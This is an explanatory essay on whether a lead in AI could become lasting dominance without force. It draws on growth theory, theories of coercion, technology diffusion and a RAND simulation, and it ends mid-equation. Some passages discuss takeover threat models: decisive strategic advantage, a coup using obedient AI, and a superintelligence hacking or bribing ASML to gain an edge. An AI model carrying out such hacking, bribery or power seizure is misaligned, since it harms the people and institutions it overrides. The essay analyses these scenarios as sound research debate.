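# Can a lead in AI become lasting dominance without force?

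## What the question asks

A country or a company has a lead in artificial intelligence when its AI is better than anyone else's. The lead can be measured in time (how many months rivals would need to catch up) or in output (how many times as productive the AI makes its owner). In earlier technologies, rivals tended to erode such leads by imitating and investing. Some researchers think this could change once AI reaches artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able to do essentially all the work that people can do. If they are right, the leader might gain lasting power over everyone else without needing to use force.

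The United States produces roughly a quarter of the world's output. Suppose AI made a country of that size four times as productive while its rivals stayed as they were, and it attacked nobody. If world output started at 100, the leader's output would rise from 25 to 100 while the others still produced 75, so its share would rise from 25 percent to 57 percent. If the others then got equally good AI, their output would rise to 300, and the leader would be back at 25 percent of a much richer world. If they only doubled their output, the leader would keep 40 percent. The outcome therefore depends largely on whether the followers can catch up, and how fast. Even if they can't, it isn't obvious that the leader would rule them, because 57 percent of world output doesn't bring 57 percent of the votes on anything, and the followers would still have their land, mines, ports and armies.

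The answer matters before anyone builds AGI. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, warn that an all-out race to AGI carries serious national security risks for the United States, and they trace the race to a belief that the first state to get there will enjoy an overwhelming and enduring advantage. If that belief is false, governments would be running those risks for a prize that doesn't exist. The evidence is thinner than the confidence on either side might suggest: CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from a Washington think tank, notes that the effect of AGI on competition between the United States and China has had comparatively little rigorous study. (CNAS uses a looser definition of AGI, human-level performance on a wide variety of tasks.)

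### A wider gap, dominance, and permanence

"The AI leader will pull away" can mean three things. The first is that the ratio of the leader's output to the followers' grows, which economists call divergence (they call a shrinking ratio convergence). The second is that the leader becomes dominant, meaning it becomes able to settle important outcomes against the wishes of all the others combined. The third is that this dominance never ends.

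Evidence that rich and poor countries are drifting apart can't, on its own, show that any single actor is on the way to dominance. Suppose ten rich countries each produce 10 units a year and a hundred poor ones each produce 1, so world output is 200. The rich countries then all use AI well and grow to 100 units each, while the poor ones use it badly and only double, to 2. A rich country was ten times the size of a poor one and is now fifty times the size. But world output is now 1,200, so the largest economy's share has risen only from 5 percent to about 8 percent, and nine others are just as big. As long as the ten keep pace with one another, none can hold more than a tenth of world output, even if the poor countries' output falls to nothing. The ten could push the poor countries around by acting together, but then the dominant actor would be an alliance, which has to hold together.

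Dominance need not last, either. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), a self-described speculative essay by Tom Davidson, considers a leader that has reached 90 percent of world output through better technology. Eventually the leader reaches the limits of technology and stops growing, and the others catch up. Davidson thinks that to keep its position, the leader would have to use its time ahead to seize something followers can't copy, and he suggests the resources of the solar system.

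In *What is a Singleton?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2005) defines a "singleton" as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top, able to prevent any threat to its own supremacy from inside or outside. The term covers more than one country's dominance, since a democratic world republic would also qualify. Bostrom thought a singleton might stay stable forever if surveillance, mind control and other security technologies let it stop internal challengers from emerging. Those are tools of policing, and wealth alone doesn't have the same effect. Anyone who claims that a peaceful lead can become permanent dominance has to explain what else would make it permanent, or concede that it would stop being peaceful at some point.

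### Where coercion begins

The answer depends on what counts as force, and philosophers have not agreed on that. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion* describes an older tradition, from Aquinas to the mid-twentieth century, that ties coercion to force and threats of force. In J. R. Lucas's 1966 version, a man is coerced when someone uses force against him or when the threat of force determines what he does.

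On Robert Nozick's 1969 account, somewhat simplified, P coerces Q when P wants to keep Q from doing something, credibly announces a consequence that would make doing it worse for Q than not doing it, and Q holds back partly for that reason. The consequence need not be violent, so economic threats can count as coercion. But an ordinary offer has the same logical form, which makes the two hard to tell apart. A robber and a company selling a life-saving drug can both make someone choose between their money and their life.

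The usual way to tell a threat from an offer is to compare it with a baseline. A threat would leave you worse off than you would otherwise have been, and an offer would not. But "otherwise" is ambiguous. In Nozick's example, a slave owner who regularly beats his slave proposes to skip one beating in return for some service. This is an offer compared with what the slave has come to expect, but a threat compared with how anyone ought to treat him. Alan Wertheimer, whose 1987 book is the standard starting point, uses the moral baseline. He holds that a proposal is coercive if it would make the recipient worse off than he ought to be, typically by violating a right, and if the recipient has no reasonable choice except to give in.

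Suppose a country that leads in AI has sold AI services to a neighbour for ten years and announces that it will stop unless the neighbour changes its foreign policy. This is a threat if we judge it against what the neighbour expected. Under Wertheimer's test, the answer depends on whether the neighbour had a right to keep buying, which the two governments would dispute.

Price increases are a milder case of the same problem. *Coercion* (2026), a lecture handout, describes Harry Frankfurt's example of a merchant who raises his prices. His customers are worse off than before, but he has only made them a worse offer. Followers of the legal economist Robert Hale go much further and treat property itself as coercive, since the state enforces the owner's right to exclude others. *Are Markets Coercive?*, a blog post about a journal article of the same name, points out that by this logic a person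 who refuses to donate a kidney coerces the dying patient who needs it. The post also criticizes the libertarian reply that voluntary exchange is non-coercive by definition.

The narrow, traditional sense of coercion, force or the threat of force, is the most useful for this question. Hale's sense would count almost any trade with a richer partner as coercion, which would make peaceful dominance impossible by definition. Honest people will still disagree about some cases under the narrow sense, and it is better to mark those as disputed than to simply declare an answer.

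| What the leader does | Status | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Conquers a rival | Coercion | Direct force |
| Threatens to invade or bomb | Coercion | Threat of force |
| Imposes an embargo | Disputed | Stopping one's own trade is not violence, but a naval blockade is force |
| Imposes export controls | Disputed | The state threatens its own firms with penalties; the foreign buyer meets only a refusal |
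| Sets monopoly prices or terms | Disputed | A poorer offer, on Frankfurt's view, but hard to turn down if nobody else sells |
| Refuses to sell | Disputed if a demand comes with it, otherwise not coercion | A bare refusal asks nothing of the buyer |
| Makes better or cheaper goods | Not coercion | Rivals lose customers, and nobody threatens them |

The answer depends heavily on how the disputed rows are classified. Davidson tentatively thinks a leader could outgrow the world only by working hard to stop its technology from spreading, most likely through the United States and its allies extending their current export controls on AI chips. A reader who counts export controls as coercion will not consider that route peaceful.

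### Power that nobody uses

Suppose the leader could do these things but does none of them. *Extreme power concentration*, a problem profile from the careers-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours, includes an invented scenario in which, by 2035, the executives of two AI companies are strong enough to dictate terms to other nations but don't need to. It's fair to ask what the other nations have lost in that scenario.

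In republican political theory, which is unrelated to the American party, the philosopher Philip Pettit holds that people are free to the extent that nobody has the capacity to interfere arbitrarily in their affairs. People subject to such a capacity are dominated, even if nobody ever exercises it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism* gives two standard illustrations. One is a slave whose kindly master leaves him alone. He faces little interference, but he is still a slave. The other, which is closer to the international case, is a colony that an empire governs with benign neglect. The colony wins independence, and its new government passes more laws than the empire did. If freedom is only the absence of interference, the colonists have become less free, which few people believe. Joseph Priestley made the same point about the lightly taxed American colonies in 1769, arguing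 that a power that could compel them to pay one penny could compel them to pay their last.

"Arbitrary" here means uncontrolled. Republicans disagree about what sort of control is enough. Some require effective rules that everyone concerned knows, while others want those under the power to share in controlling it. A dominant AI power would fail both tests if no treaty bound it and no other country had a say. Critics object that this is just an obscure way of describing how secure people are against interference, so a reliably benevolent leader would pose no problem. Pettit replies that a reliably benevolent master is still a master, and that the remedy is to reduce his power, because improving his character would leave that power intact. The reply seems strongest over long periods, because a change of government can replace a benevolent leader with one who isn't, without reducing the capacity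 to interfere. The theory doesn't condemn wealth or trade as such. Pettit (2006), in *Freedom in the market*, argues for limits on property and exchange without treating commerce as suspect.

Republican domination can hold between just two parties, so a large country may dominate one small neighbour and nobody else. Dominating all others combined is much harder, and Bostrom's best-known term, "decisive strategic advantage", requires even more. Under his 2014 definition, an actor has this advantage when its superiority, in technology and in other respects, is "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". The word "enable" makes this a capacity too, and how much superiority is sufficient depends on the opposition. The EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* observes that a technology good enough to dominate the world of the year 1000 might not be enough today, and that domination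 may be much harder than destruction. A country able to destroy its rivals' cities cannot necessarily govern them, but even a poor country with that ability has bargaining power that measures of economic output don't capture.

The economic counterpart is newer. In the RAND report *Decisive Economic Advantage*, Sytsma (2026) uses the title phrase for a state of competition in which economic feedback keeps widening a lead until the follower cannot close it in time to matter. He too separates the capacity for dominance from any intention to use it.

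### Countries, blocs and companies

No country or company is close to dominance today. 80,000 Hours points out that no country earns more than a quarter of world output and no company earns as much as 1 percent. By Forethought's count, the United States and its allies together already produce more than half, but they do not dominate the world in the sense used here, partly because they are not one actor. Their governments disagree, compete for the same customers and answer to different voters.

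A company, by contrast, can act as a unit, and Davidson expects it to be better than a country at turning down deals that would help rivals catch up. But it starts from a tiny share, and its government has strong security reasons to step in before the company gets big. Davidson thinks it unlikely that a single company could outgrow the world, though more plausible than it sounds. A country is between the two. Its government can enforce a policy, but it also has many firms that would each like to sell the new technology abroad.

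### Growth, shares and catching up

An economy grows exponentially when it grows by the same percentage every year. By Davidson's rough figure, countries in recent history have doubled their output about every thirty years. If two economies grow at the same rate, the ratio of their sizes stays constant. An economy eight times the size of another today will still be eight times its size in a century, although the gap in dollars will be much larger.

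Shares of world output change only when growth rates differ, but a modest difference can shift them a long way if it lasts. A leader that starts with a quarter of the world's output and grows at 5 percent a year while everyone else grows at 2 percent passes half after about 38 years and 90 percent after about 114. The open question is whether such a difference could last for a century while the followers can see what the leader is doing.

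A country's share of world output depends on how statisticians convert currencies. Comparisons at market prices use the going exchange rate, so a haircut that costs $40 in a rich country counts five times as much as the same haircut at $8 in a poor one. Comparisons at purchasing power count the two haircuts equally, which raises the measured output of countries where local services are cheap. The United States has the largest economy at market prices, but China has the largest at purchasing power. Market prices are the better guide to what a country can buy abroad, such as foreign chips, and purchasing power is the better guide to what it can build and staff at home. A forecast that a leader will pass half of world output is therefore ambiguous unless it specifies the measure.

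The main force against a lasting difference in growth rates is diffusion, the spread of a technology from its inventors to others by sale, copying, training, migration or theft. Diffusion makes catch-up growth possible, in which a poorer economy grows fast because it can adopt techniques that others have already discovered. This is how Japan and China grew much faster than the United States for long stretches of the twentieth century. Davidson's example from AI is DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model whose makers copied American companies' training techniques and improved on them.

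A follower that is catching up usually remains some years behind, and the faster the leader grows, the larger the gap in wealth those years create. At 2 percent growth a year, a leader five years ahead is about 10 percent richer. At 30 percent, the same five-year lead makes it nearly four times as rich, even though the follower copies just as quickly. Davidson's argument starts from the possibility that AGI would make growth superexponential, meaning that the percentage growth rate itself would rise each year. The larger economy would then pull away simply because it is larger.

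## The argument from growth theory

A country today can spend its output on more factories and machines, but it still needs people to run them, and its population grows slowly however much it spends. Tom Davidson's essay for Forethought starts from the idea that AGI would remove this limit. If AI and robots could do both the mental and the physical work, a country could expand its workforce by spending its output on chips, power stations and robots. The larger workforce would produce more output, which the country could spend on expanding it further.

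This loop alone makes growth fast but doesn't accelerate it. If twice as many machines and AI workers produce twice as much, and the country reinvests the same share of its output every year, the percentage growth rate stays constant. Growth accelerates through research, because a larger AI workforce also makes more discoveries, and a discovery, unlike a machine, is available to every worker at once. Doubling the inputs then eventually more than doubles the output, which economists call increasing returns to scale, and each doubling of output takes less time than the one before.

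### The equation

Davidson draws his growth curves with this equation:

Y(t) = Y0/(1 − kY0t)

Y0 is the country's initial output, t is the number of years since then, and k is a constant. In an economy that follows this equation, the percentage growth rate equals k times current output, so an economy twice the size of another grows at twice the rate.

Suppose two countries neither trade nor copy each other. The leader starts with an output of 30 and the follower with 20. If k is 0.001, the leader at first grows at 3 percent a year and the follower at 2 percent.

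| Year | Leader's output | Leader's growth rate | Follower's output | Follower's growth rate | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 3% | 20 | 2% | 1.5 |
| 10 | 43 | 4.3% | 25 | 2.5% | 1.7 |
| 20 | 75 | 7.5% | 33 | 3.3% | 2.25 |
| 30 | 300 | 30% | 50 | 5% | 6 |
| 33 | 3,000 | 300% | 59 | 5.9% | 51 |

For two decades the gap widens slowly, and most of the divergence comes in the last few years. Four months after year 33, the leader's output becomes infinite. No real economy can do that, so the equation must stop applying before then, but we can't work out from the equation when.

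The leader's lead in time never changes. The follower reaches an output of 30 after 16 years and 8 months, then repeats the leader's path with the same delay. The ratio of their outputs rises so much only because the leader grows more and more in that length of time. Davidson makes the same point without infinities. At 3 percent growth, a country that is 50 percent larger than its rival is about 14 years ahead. If output eventually doubles every two years, 14 years is seven doublings, so the leader is 128 times as large and has over 99 percent of the two countries' combined output. A moderate lead therefore becomes overwhelming only if output eventually doubles every couple of years. Davidson finds this plausible, and thinks the doubling time could fall to weeks near the limits of technology.

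### Whether growth would accelerate

Davidson acknowledges that most economists don't expect AGI to speed up growth by much. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) make the fullest case that it would in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, where they weigh three arguments for explosive growth against nine objections. They define explosive growth as a year in which world output exceeds 130 percent of its previous maximum, and they give about even odds that widespread automation followed by such growth will happen this century.

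The main argument uses a standard model of growth through research, in which output is Y = AK^β. K is everything that investment can produce, which after AGI includes AI workers, and β measures how strongly output responds to K. A is productivity, which research raises, though ideas get harder to find as A rises. The ratio λ/φ measures how much extra research eventually raises productivity. Growth accelerates if λ/φ + β is greater than 1. If doubling K doubles output, β is 1, and any positive return to research is enough. With published estimates of how much harder ideas have become to find, the condition holds for any β above about 0.68.

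That condition is easy to meet, but meeting it doesn't guarantee divergence as fast as in the table. More generally, output can grow at a rate proportional to Y^c, and Davidson's equation is the case where c is 2. Growth accelerates whenever c exceeds 1. When c is 2, a leader that is 50 percent larger has a 50 percent higher growth rate, but when c is 1.25 its growth rate is only about 11 percent higher, so followers would have much longer to respond.

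Erdil and Besiroglu also describe a route to explosive growth that needs no new technology after AGI. If an AI that does one person's work is cheap enough, an economy can build workers faster than a human population can grow. They put the cost at about $15,000 per worker, using 2023 hardware prices and a middle estimate of how much computation a brain performs. At that cost, a country that saved a fifth of its output would grow at 30 percent a year. If the brain performs ten times as much computation, explosive growth looked unlikely at 2023 prices, but hardware prices halve roughly every two and a half years.

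This second route would help a leader much less. Growth would be very fast, but everyone who had the AI would grow at about the same rate, whatever their size. The ratio of the leader's size to the follower's would therefore rise only until the follower started. A leader that began growing at 30 percent a year three years before the follower would multiply its lead by about 2.2, and the ratio would then stay there. Davidson's argument requires growth to keep accelerating, so evidence for explosive growth does not automatically support it.

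The growth economist Charles Jones makes the main case against acceleration in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026). He notes that computers can invert matrices very quickly, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert. He calls such tasks weak links, because the slowest necessary task limits the whole process, and he argues that growth won't accelerate until machines do the vast majority of them.

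*Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026), a preliminary paper whose numbers may change, gives the formal version of this argument. Its key quantity is the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. When σ is below 1, total output stays finite even with an infinite amount of some tasks. Jones and Tonetti set σ at 0.3 and find that if AI became infinitely productive at cognitive work worth a third of GDP, GDP would rise by only 18 percent.

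The 18 percent assumes that the other two thirds of the economy stay fixed, so the people whom AI replaces do nothing else. Erdil and Besiroglu use the same kind of production function but let the freed resources move to the remaining tasks. With the same numbers, their formula gives a gain of about 78 percent. They argue from this that growth could be explosive for a time even if AI takes over only 90 percent of tasks, provided it does so within ten years, though they consider this their weakest argument. It is hard to know in advance how many displaced accountants could become electricians or nurses.

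In Jones and Tonetti's simulations of future growth, workers do move between tasks, and growth still accelerates slowly. The first simulation continues the pattern of American private business since 1950, in which machines got better at their tasks 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people did at theirs. Growth then reaches only 2.5 percent a year by 2075. The second assumes that the whole economy behaves like the computer industry, where the gap was 9.5 points. Incomes then become infinite around 2060, but only once machines have taken over the last weak links.

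In the historical half of the paper, Jones and Tonetti find that if American businesses had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, at least 87 percent of their later productivity growth would have disappeared. (*Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), Markus' Academy's summary of a talk they gave at Princeton, puts automation's contribution to past growth at around half.) This finding helps both sides, because it suggests that automation has been very powerful but has needed to keep reaching new tasks. The measurement behind it is fragile, though. Jones and Tonetti estimated how many tasks each industry had automated by asking ChatGPT's Deep Research tool, a step they call heroic. If the true rate of automation was half of what ChatGPT reported, the machines' minimum advantage over people falls from 3.6 points a year to 0.1.

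In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) attributes most of the disagreement between economists and AI researchers to weak links. In the blog post *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), Bayesian Investor forecasts at least 30 percent growth by 2040, compared with 13 percent in Jones's fastest scenario, because Bayesian Investor expects automation to come sooner than Jones allows.

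Erdil and Besiroglu reply to several kinds of bottleneck argument. They say that if AI takes over tasks at a steady pace, growth is slow at first and very fast at the end, because the last tasks to be automated are the ones holding back everything else. As for physical limits, the Earth receives about a thousand times the energy people use from sunlight, and built-up land covers only about 1.5 percent of the habitable surface. China's economy has grown by about 15 percent in a single year, and explosive growth would require only twice that rate.

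Both camps find that growth explodes if machines can do everything, but they disagree about whether and when that will happen. Since AGI means AI that can do essentially all human work, weak links mostly make it uncertain how soon AGI will arrive and spread. But "essentially all" could still leave out a few percent of tasks. If even that few always need a person, growth in Jones and Tonetti's model eventually slows to the rate at which people get better at those tasks, which Jones and Tonetti assume is half a percent a year. The leader and the follower would eventually grow at about the same slow rate, and the ratio between them would stop rising.

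If growth accelerated slowly, followers would also have time to catch up, because being several years behind is only a small disadvantage while growth stays low. Davidson's argument is best read as conditional on very fast growth, which is plausible but far from established.

### Trade

The table above also leaves out trade. Countries that trade can use one another's machines, materials and inventions, so their growth depends on the size of the whole trading group. Suppose the United States has an output of 25 and the other countries have a combined output of 75, and they trade with each other but not with the United States. Everyone gets AGI at the same time, and k is again 0.001. After ten years, American output has grown to 33 and the other countries' output to 300, so the American share has fallen from 25 percent to 10 percent.

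Davidson concludes that a country must produce more than half of world output before it can outgrow the rest of the world by acting alone. He thinks an AI leader could plausibly reach that share, and cites Britain's rise during the Industrial Revolution as a precedent. A large enough bloc of countries would already exceed it.

Forethought doubts that the United States could get past half of world output by striking good bargains with one country at a time. A country with a quarter of world output can't demand much, because its share shrinks towards zero if it walks away from a deal. The obvious fair bargain would leave everyone's share unchanged. And a century of trade has not given the United States a majority of world output.

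The figure of one half assumes that the rest of the world acts as a single trading group. If it split into rival blocs that didn't trade or share ideas, the leader would only need to be larger than the biggest of them. A leader with 35 percent of world output could outgrow two separate blocs with 33 and 32 percent. In practice, some goods and ideas would still pass between blocs, because a third country can buy a machine from one and resell it to another. One half is a reasonable benchmark if the world stays connected, though the threshold could be lower if it doesn't.

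### Self-sufficiency

No country makes everything it needs for growth. Davidson's example is semiconductors, whose production involves many essential steps in different countries. The Dutch company ASML supplies machines that chipmakers need, and the United States would have to rediscover much of what ASML knows before it could build the machines itself. If the leader stopped trading, its output would fall sharply.

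Davidson replies that the output of the leader's rivals would fall too. If the leader has 55 percent of world output and an end to trade cuts everyone's output to a third, the leader still has 55 percent and can now outgrow the others. The loss might also be brief. An economy that doubles every year would regain its former output in about 19 months, compared with 37 years at 3 percent growth. The leader could also decouple gradually, so that its output grew more slowly for a while but never fell. Or it could use its strong position to negotiate terms that avoid the loss and still leave it on course to outgrow everyone. It is disputed whether an embargo, or the threat of one to obtain such terms, counts as coercion.

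The reply works less well if the losses are unequal. If the leader's output fell to a quarter and everyone else's only to a half, its share would drop from 55 percent to 38, putting it behind the others combined. The leader would also probably lose advanced chips in particular, which its AI workforce runs on, so cutting off trade could slow the growth that was supposed to make the loss brief. Davidson isn't convinced by the objection, and he is probably right that an economy already growing very fast could survive decoupling. But the leader would have to reach that growth rate while still buying from the countries it meant to outgrow.

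### Diffusion

Davidson takes the spread of technology much more seriously than his other objections, and he says he is most uncertain about it. When OpenAI announced o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, it published a graph showing that performance improved with more computation at the time of use. Davidson thinks the announcement alone made similar systems much easier to build. A company that sells access to its AI also lets foreign developers train their own models on the AI's answers. Robots and phones are even easier to study because anyone who buys one can take it apart.

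A leading country trying to outgrow the world could guard its technology more closely, but its own companies would have a strong incentive to sell it. Suppose the leader produces 60 and the other countries produce 40. One of the leader's companies sells a foreign manufacturer a system for designing robots. The deal adds 3 to the leader's output and 6 to everyone else's, partly because other foreign firms learn from the buyer. The leader is richer, but its share of world output has fallen from 60 percent to about 58 percent. A government trying to outgrow the world would therefore have to ban a sale that makes its own country richer.

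In principle, the leader could sell its knowledge at a price that covered everything foreigners would learn from it. But Forethought notes that a foreign buyer doesn't pay for what its neighbours pick up, so the price in an ordinary deal between companies leaves that out. To charge the full price, the leader's government would have to block those deals and negotiate with the followers as a group, which Davidson says would take very impressive coordination.

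#### AI in foreign factories

Davidson also has a specific reason to expect a lot of diffusion. An American company that built AGI would have an enormous supply of mental work to sell, but mental work is worth most when it is combined with factories, raw materials and manual labor, most of which are outside the United States. American AI would therefore instruct workers in Germany, say, on how to build better robots with the factories and machines they already have. Those robots, and the next generation they built, would be in Germany.

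If several American companies competed to sell the AI, the German manufacturers might keep most of the profit. A single seller could charge monopoly prices and take most of the profit itself, though whether that counts as commerce or coercion is again disputed. Either way, the physical production would happen in Germany. Davidson adds in the discussion of the essay that it would therefore count towards German output and that the German government could tax it.

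An export ban would stop this, but it would cost American AI companies much of their revenue, and Chinese companies might take the business. American politicians would also have to explain why they were making their own voters and friendly democracies poorer to end up ahead of other countries. England once banned industrial machinery and skilled workers from leaving the country, but Erdil and Besiroglu call those bans largely ineffective.

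The German example doesn't show who would end up with the wealth. American companies could own the German factories, or use their profits to buy factories around the world, and they could instruct their AI not to help anyone copy American technology. Davidson raises these possibilities but doesn't resolve them. Foreign ownership would move much of the income to the leader, but the German government could still tax or nationalise the factories inside its borders. To prevent that, the owners would need either the government's cooperation or some means of forcing it.

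### Can copying keep up with AI?

The sharpest disagreement over diffusion is with Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario of very rapid AI progress. His *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019) disputes the common view that a gradual AI transition would resemble the Industrial Revolution, with trade and theft keeping the leaders close together. He made a similar point in the comments on the LessWrong copy of Forethought's essay.

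His main argument is that rivals couldn't copy the leader's products fast enough. Suppose AI lets the leader make progress at a hundred times the normal pace. German engineers who take apart one of its products still work at human speed, so they need months or years to understand it and set up their own production. By then the product is obsolete. Davidson answered that AI that makes inventing a hundred times faster should do the same for copying, which is easier than inventing because the copier starts with clues.

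Kokotajlo and Davidson made different assumptions about the countries behind the leader. Kokotajlo imagined that one country has superintelligence (AI far beyond the best human minds) and the others have nothing comparable. Davidson imagined that the United States gets superintelligence first, China follows six months later, and Europe can buy AI from both.

The size of a six-month lead depends on how fast output doubles. If output doubles once a year, the follower has about 70 percent as much as the leader. If it doubles once a month, the leader has 64 times as much as the follower. But if better AI shortens the delay in step with the doubling time, so that the follower is always half a doubling behind, the follower keeps about 70 percent of the leader's output however fast both grow. Kokotajlo expects the delay to shrink much less than the doubling time, while Davidson assumed in the original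 argument that the two shrink roughly together.

Davidson conceded much of this. He calculated that in a scenario like *AI 2027*, where AI rapidly improves its own software, a six-month lead might be equivalent to having a thousand times as many researchers, each much smarter and thinking four times as fast. He agreed that German companies using Chinese AI could well be too slow to catch up. But he expects the rapid software gains to run out eventually, after which Germany would have AI about as good as anyone's. If the build-up of robots and factories still had years to go at that point, Germany could have enough time to catch up.

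Kokotajlo expects the software and industrial phases to overlap, so that the leader could have more than half of the world's useful productive capacity within six months. He said he was extremely unconfident in his picture of this phase. He put the chance of an especially fast version, in which superintelligence develops something like self-copying nanotechnology within three months, at more than 5 percent but less than half. Davidson agreed with the 5 percent figure. In his essay, he estimates that physical capital would take about a year to double after AGI, though it could take less time after a large jump in software.

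They also disagreed about what would leak. Kokotajlo argued that once AI did the research, few people would know anything worth stealing, and spies couldn't join a workforce of AIs in a data centre. Davidson accepted this but thought that spying and hacking account for only a small part of diffusion, and that companies reveal more by selling and describing their products. Kokotajlo replied that the leader would keep its best AI and machines in house and sell only the second best, so followers with plenty of money could still be unable to buy the technology they needed to compete.

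That only works if the leader controls the sellers. A single company with a monopoly could hold back its best systems, and so could a government with firm control over several companies. Two American companies of equal strength would each be tempted to sell the better system before the other did. Davidson noted that even a single AI company might sell to German firms that copied other American firms' products, since it would earn money from both the German and the American firms.

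Davidson's best counterexample was ASML. If the leader wanted better chipmaking machines, it would need ASML's knowledge, and ASML could hold out for a large share of the profits or wait six months and deal with the runner-up. Kokotajlo thought a superintelligence could get around this by hiring away staff, buying out suppliers, hacking the company or bribing its directors. Davidson doubted that hacking would work, because companies like ASML keep their secrets on isolated machines and in people's heads, and he thought that going straight to the suppliers would delay the leader by many months. Hacking and bribery are not force in the narrow sense, but a leader that relied on them would no longer be winning by growing faster.

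Even Kokotajlo, the more confident of the two, doesn't think growth alone would make a lead permanent. He used the deliberately extreme example of Israel reaching superintelligence six months before anyone else, and argued that it could outgrow the world if nobody attacked or blockaded it. But he added that Israel would at some point have to turn its economic advantage into conquest or claim resources in space, because otherwise the rest of the world would catch up.

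Kokotajlo had also found a mistake in his 2019 argument, which treated a lead in ideas as if it were a lead in time. He compares two projects to cars that join a motorway three seconds apart. As both accelerate, the distance between them grows, but the gap remains three seconds. If each project makes only a tenth of the discoveries it uses and takes the rest from public research, it is as if a strong wind were pushing both cars. The distance still grows slightly, but the gap in seconds shrinks a lot. A leader therefore keeps its time lead through an acceleration only if most of the progress is its own and stays private. This makes diffusion at least as important as Davidson said.

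### Half of what?

Even if everyone agrees to measure output at market prices, Davidson's threshold of one half can be misleading, because prices fall when something becomes abundant. A leader could therefore produce vastly more while its share of world output rises much less.

The size of this effect depends on the same elasticity of substitution, σ, that limits growth in Jones and Tonetti. Suppose the leader sells only AI services, the other countries sell everything else, and each side begins with half of world income. The leader's output then grows tenfold while the others' output stays the same. If σ is 2, so that buyers readily use AI services in place of other things, the leader's share of income rises to 76 percent. If σ is 1, it stays at half. If σ is 0.5, the price of AI services falls by 99 percent relative to everything else, and the leader's share drops to 9 percent. Most of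 the income then goes to the owners of whatever is still scarce, such as land, minerals or machines that only one company can make.

This example is extreme, because a real leader would also use AI to mine, build and manufacture, and the more kinds of goods it can make for itself, the less it suffers from low prices. Still, it shows that market share can badly understate what a country can physically do. Robots that sell for almost nothing can still build factories, ports and weapons. When Kokotajlo speaks of the leader having more than half of world output, he explicitly weights output by how useful it is for further growth. That measure fits Davidson's argument better than market prices do, but no statistical agency publishes it, so governments might find it hard to tell whether anyone had passed half.

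### Davidson's conclusion

Davidson considers the argument from accelerating growth "pretty strong", especially for a trading bloc, but he doesn't know whether it succeeds, because the diffusion objection also seems strong to him. He tentatively thinks the leader likely could outgrow the rest of the world if it made a concerted effort to keep its technology from spreading, but he finds it unclear whether it would make that effort. He is also "pretty unsure" whether diffusion would keep the United States, or a bloc it led, below 90 percent of world output. He sets aside the possibility that other countries would intervene by force, and he treats space resources and the fear of setting a precedent as separate questions.

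Davidson names two groups that might make the effort. One is the United States and its allies, if they extended their controls on AI chips to shut authoritarian countries out of AGI. Whether export controls count as coercion is disputed, and the winner would be an alliance rather than a single country. The other is a small group that seizes power in the leading country and uses obedient AI to run its government and economy. That group could forbid any sale that helped foreigners catch up, but its coup would be a use of force at home, even if the country never threatened anyone abroad. If neither group acts, he expects competing American companies to sell AI to the rest of the world, along with much of the related technology.

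## A simulation of two competing blocs

Davidson couldn't settle whether rivals would copy a leader's technology faster than the leader pulled away. Sytsma's RAND report models the same problem with equations in which copying shrinks a lead and feedback widens it. He ran the equations 4,000 times under different assumptions to see how often each effect was stronger.

The leader wins if it gains a decisive economic advantage, meaning a lead that keeps widening and that the follower can't close in time, barring a large outside shock. The lead can be any size, so a leader only 10 percent richer than its rival might qualify, while one ten times as rich doesn't if the gap is closing.

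### The gaps and how they change

Sytsma imagines two blocs that each make a single good with capital, human workers and AI workers. An AI worker can do any job a person can, and does the work of between one and sixteen people. He tracks the leader's advantage in four respects:

- Technology (Δx) is how productive each unit of labour is, whether human or AI.
- Deployment (Δz) is how much extra labour per person the bloc gets by putting AI to work.
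- Hardware (Δh) is the capacity to run AI, such as chips, data centres and power.
- Capital (Δκ) is everything else that investment builds, per person.

Each gap is the natural logarithm of a ratio, so 0 means parity, 0.69 means the leader has twice as much, and 4.6 means it has a hundred times as much. Together they determine the gap in income per person:

Δy = 0.3Δκ + 0.7(Δx + Δz)

If the leader's technology is twice as good as the follower's and its effective labour per person is twice as large, its income per person is about 2.6 times the follower's at first, and four times once its capital has grown to match. Sytsma runs one version of the simulation in which capital adjusts at once and another in which it takes years.

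Three equations describe how the other gaps change each year:

Technology: dΔx/dt = φ + λxΔx + β × (the smaller of Δz and Δh)

Deployment: dΔz/dt = ξ + ρΔx + λzΔz − τ × (any excess of Δz over Δh)

Hardware: dΔh/dt = ψ + μΔy + λhΔh

The terms φ, ξ and ψ represent the leader's head start. They last between three months and two years and then fade. With φ at 0.5, for example, the leader's technology would be about 65 percent better than the follower's after a year.

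The three λ terms give the rate at which each gap grows or shrinks when left alone. A negative λ means the gap closes as the follower imitates or invests, and at −0.14 it halves about every five years. In the simulations, λz and λh are always negative, but λx can be positive. The technology gap then widens on its own because better AI speeds up the development of still better AI, a feedback loop known as an intelligence explosion.

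The remaining terms link the gaps to each other. β represents learning from deployment. A bloc that uses more AI collects more data and experience, so its technology improves faster. ρ represents the reverse effect, in which better technology leads to wider use. μ is the rate at which extra income turns into extra hardware. τ holds deployment back when the leader lacks the hardware to support it, and the technology equation then counts only the AI that the leader can run.

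The equations are the same for both blocs apart from the head start. They have no term for the size of either bloc, the factor on which Davidson's argument depends.

### Divergence without an intelligence explosion

When λx is negative, technology spreads to the follower, and a technology gap would close on its own. The leader can still pull away if deployment keeps reopening the gap.

When the leader has plenty of hardware, only technology and deployment matter. Once the head start has faded, the technology gap widens if the learning from deployment, βΔz, is greater than the loss to imitation, |λx|Δx. The deployment gap widens if ρΔx is greater than |λz|Δz. So the first condition needs Δz/Δx to be above |λx|/β, and the second needs it to be below ρ/|λz|. Some ratio satisfies both only if

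βρ > λxλz

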